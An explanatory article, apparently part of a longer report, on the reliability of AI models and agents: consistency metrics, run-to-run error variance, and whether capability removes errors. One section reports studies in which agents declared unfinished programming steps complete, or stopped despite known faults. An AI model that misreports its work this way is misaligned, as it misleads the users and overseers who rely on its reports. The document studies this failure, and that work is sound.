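Models sometimes answer wrongly even when they give the correct answer a substantial probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, measuring the probability as each model began its answer. In instruction-tuned models, they made up 16% to 47% of hallucinations, and the share rose with model size. Such errors did not necessarily become more common, because larger models make fewer errors from lack of knowledge, which would raise the share of every other kind.

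### Succeeding every time

**pass@k** is the chance that an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts at a task, and **pass^k** is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. Benchmarks average both measures over their tasks.

In this invented example, two agents each try ten tasks five times:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
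|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 100% on eight tasks, 0% on two | 80% on every task |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | almost 100% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

Agent B looks better if someone can check five attempts and keep the best one. But a company that has to rely on a single attempt would probably prefer agent A, because the company can learn which two tasks to give to a person.

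Real models also differ in how consistently they complete the tasks they can do. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 long programming tasks, with four attempts at each. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 17.8% of its attempts and Gemini 4 Argon completed 10.1%, but Argon completed 19 of the tasks at least once and Fable completed 17. On those tasks, Fable succeeded in an average of about 2.9 of its four attempts and Argon in about 1.5. The models ran in different scaffolds, which may explain part of this difference.

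In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) looked for a trend in reliability over time. They tested 15 models released over 24 months, from early 2024 to mid-2026, on the 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline customer service tasks. They ran each task five times, then tried reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changes in data formats. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to these changes, and how well the agent's confidence predicts success.

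Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate in customer service and very small on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Most models handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to rewording of the instructions. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

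Recent models are better calibrated, so their stated confidence is closer to their real success rate. But they haven't consistently become better at telling their successes from their failures, and on GAIA some of the newest models were worse at it. For example, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

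Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which makes their runs vary more. Another possible reason is the measure of consistency, which is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore scores as less consistent, even though it has improved.

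The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and it measured task success rather than how often models invented facts. Even so, its results suggest that one good answer from a newer model is weak evidence that its next answer will be good.

### Whether errors become more random

Inconsistent errors are easier to catch than consistent ones, because running the agent again may give a different answer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two mathematically:

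error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right dose is 250 mg, and a model answers 300 mg in half its runs and 500 mg in the other half. Its average answer is 400 mg, so the bias is 150 mg and its square is 22,500. Each answer is 100 mg from the average, so the variance is 10,000. The squared bias and the variance add up to a total error of 32,500. Variance makes up about 31% of that total, a share that Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence.

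One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and safety questions, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared long and short runs on the same question. The errors in the longer runs were still more random, even though accuracy was similar. This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that length causes the randomness. A model that becomes confused early in a run may reason for longer and also give an arbitrary answer.

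Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the remaining errors became less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so the larger models tended to be right on average but their answers still varied from run to run.

Combining several runs is a fairly simple way to reduce random errors. In a test with o4-mini, averaging the model's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of runs and left the bias unchanged. Averaging four runs in the dose example would cut the variance from 10,000 to 2,500, but the expected answer would still be 400 mg. If the scaffold cuts off the dosing table in every run, all the runs may agree on the same wrong dose. The method also works poorly for actions, since an agent can't combine several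 emails after sending them.

### Reports of work that isn't finished

Each task in Multi-step SWE is a chain of 5 to 15 steps, such as upgrading a program to successive versions of a language. The agent has two to four hours for each step and builds on the code it wrote earlier. Hidden tests then check the result. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed the whole task in only 18.5% of its attempts.

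Zeng and colleagues labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports to see how agents described their failures. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it named specific problems but stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left. The agent cited the time limit in only 3%, and the remaining 19% ended without a report.

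A report of completion was a poor guide to whether the work was complete, but stronger models' reports were more informative:

| Model | Steps failed overall | Steps failed after a report of completion with no problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

Failure was considerably less likely when Opus 5.5 reported no gaps, but about as likely as usual when Grok 4.7 reported none. Opus and Fable also reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, compared with at most 37% for any other model. This could be because they are better at finding faults, had more training in honest reporting, or both.

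Many of these reports were probably careless rather than invented. Agents tended to stop once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one run, Fable 5.1 built a web page layout program that passed every public test but got the size of certain elements wrong. Only 2 public tests covered those elements, while 22 hidden tests did. The agent was right to report that the public tests passed, but those results didn't justify concluding that the work was complete.

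In other runs, the agent had already found evidence of the fault. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that its program returned an error value where the documentation specified zero. It left this unchanged because the old code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Successful runs more often compared the program with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original application. If an agent misreads the instructions, tests it writes from that misreading won't reveal the error.

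### Will capability remove these errors?

There is a good case that greater capability will remove many of these errors. A model that knows more has to guess less often, and the leading models on AA-Omniscience now answer far fewer questions wrongly than those of a year ago. On HalluHard, the larger and newer models in each family did better on average. For a fixed job like the pharmacist's question, continued progress could make errors rare, because models improve while the guideline gets no harder to read.

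But people give more capable agents longer jobs, so the finished document can be more likely to contain an error even when each claim is less likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, an answer with ten claims and an error rate of 1% per claim had about a 10% chance of containing an error. If the error rate falls to 0.1% but the agent now writes reports with 1,000 claims, that chance rises to about 63%.

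Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but argue that current models are far from perfect and that harder benchmarks will keep appearing. Their argument is a good reason to measure reliability separately, but it is weaker as a prediction about any particular job, because a harder benchmark doesn't make models less reliable on an old task.

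Training is the other reason for doubt, because tests that give no credit for abstaining reward guessing. Gemini's fall from 88% to 4% suggests that developers can reduce this guessing if they choose to. Fable 5.2 leads in knowledge, but when it lacks the correct answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of abstaining.

It is less clear whether models that show restraint on short questions also show it in long tasks. GPT-5-nano's results suggest they may not. An agent that has spent three hours on a program also has to judge its own work, which is harder than declining a trivia question. None of these studies tested this directly by counting the unsupported claims in the same long documents over several generations of models.
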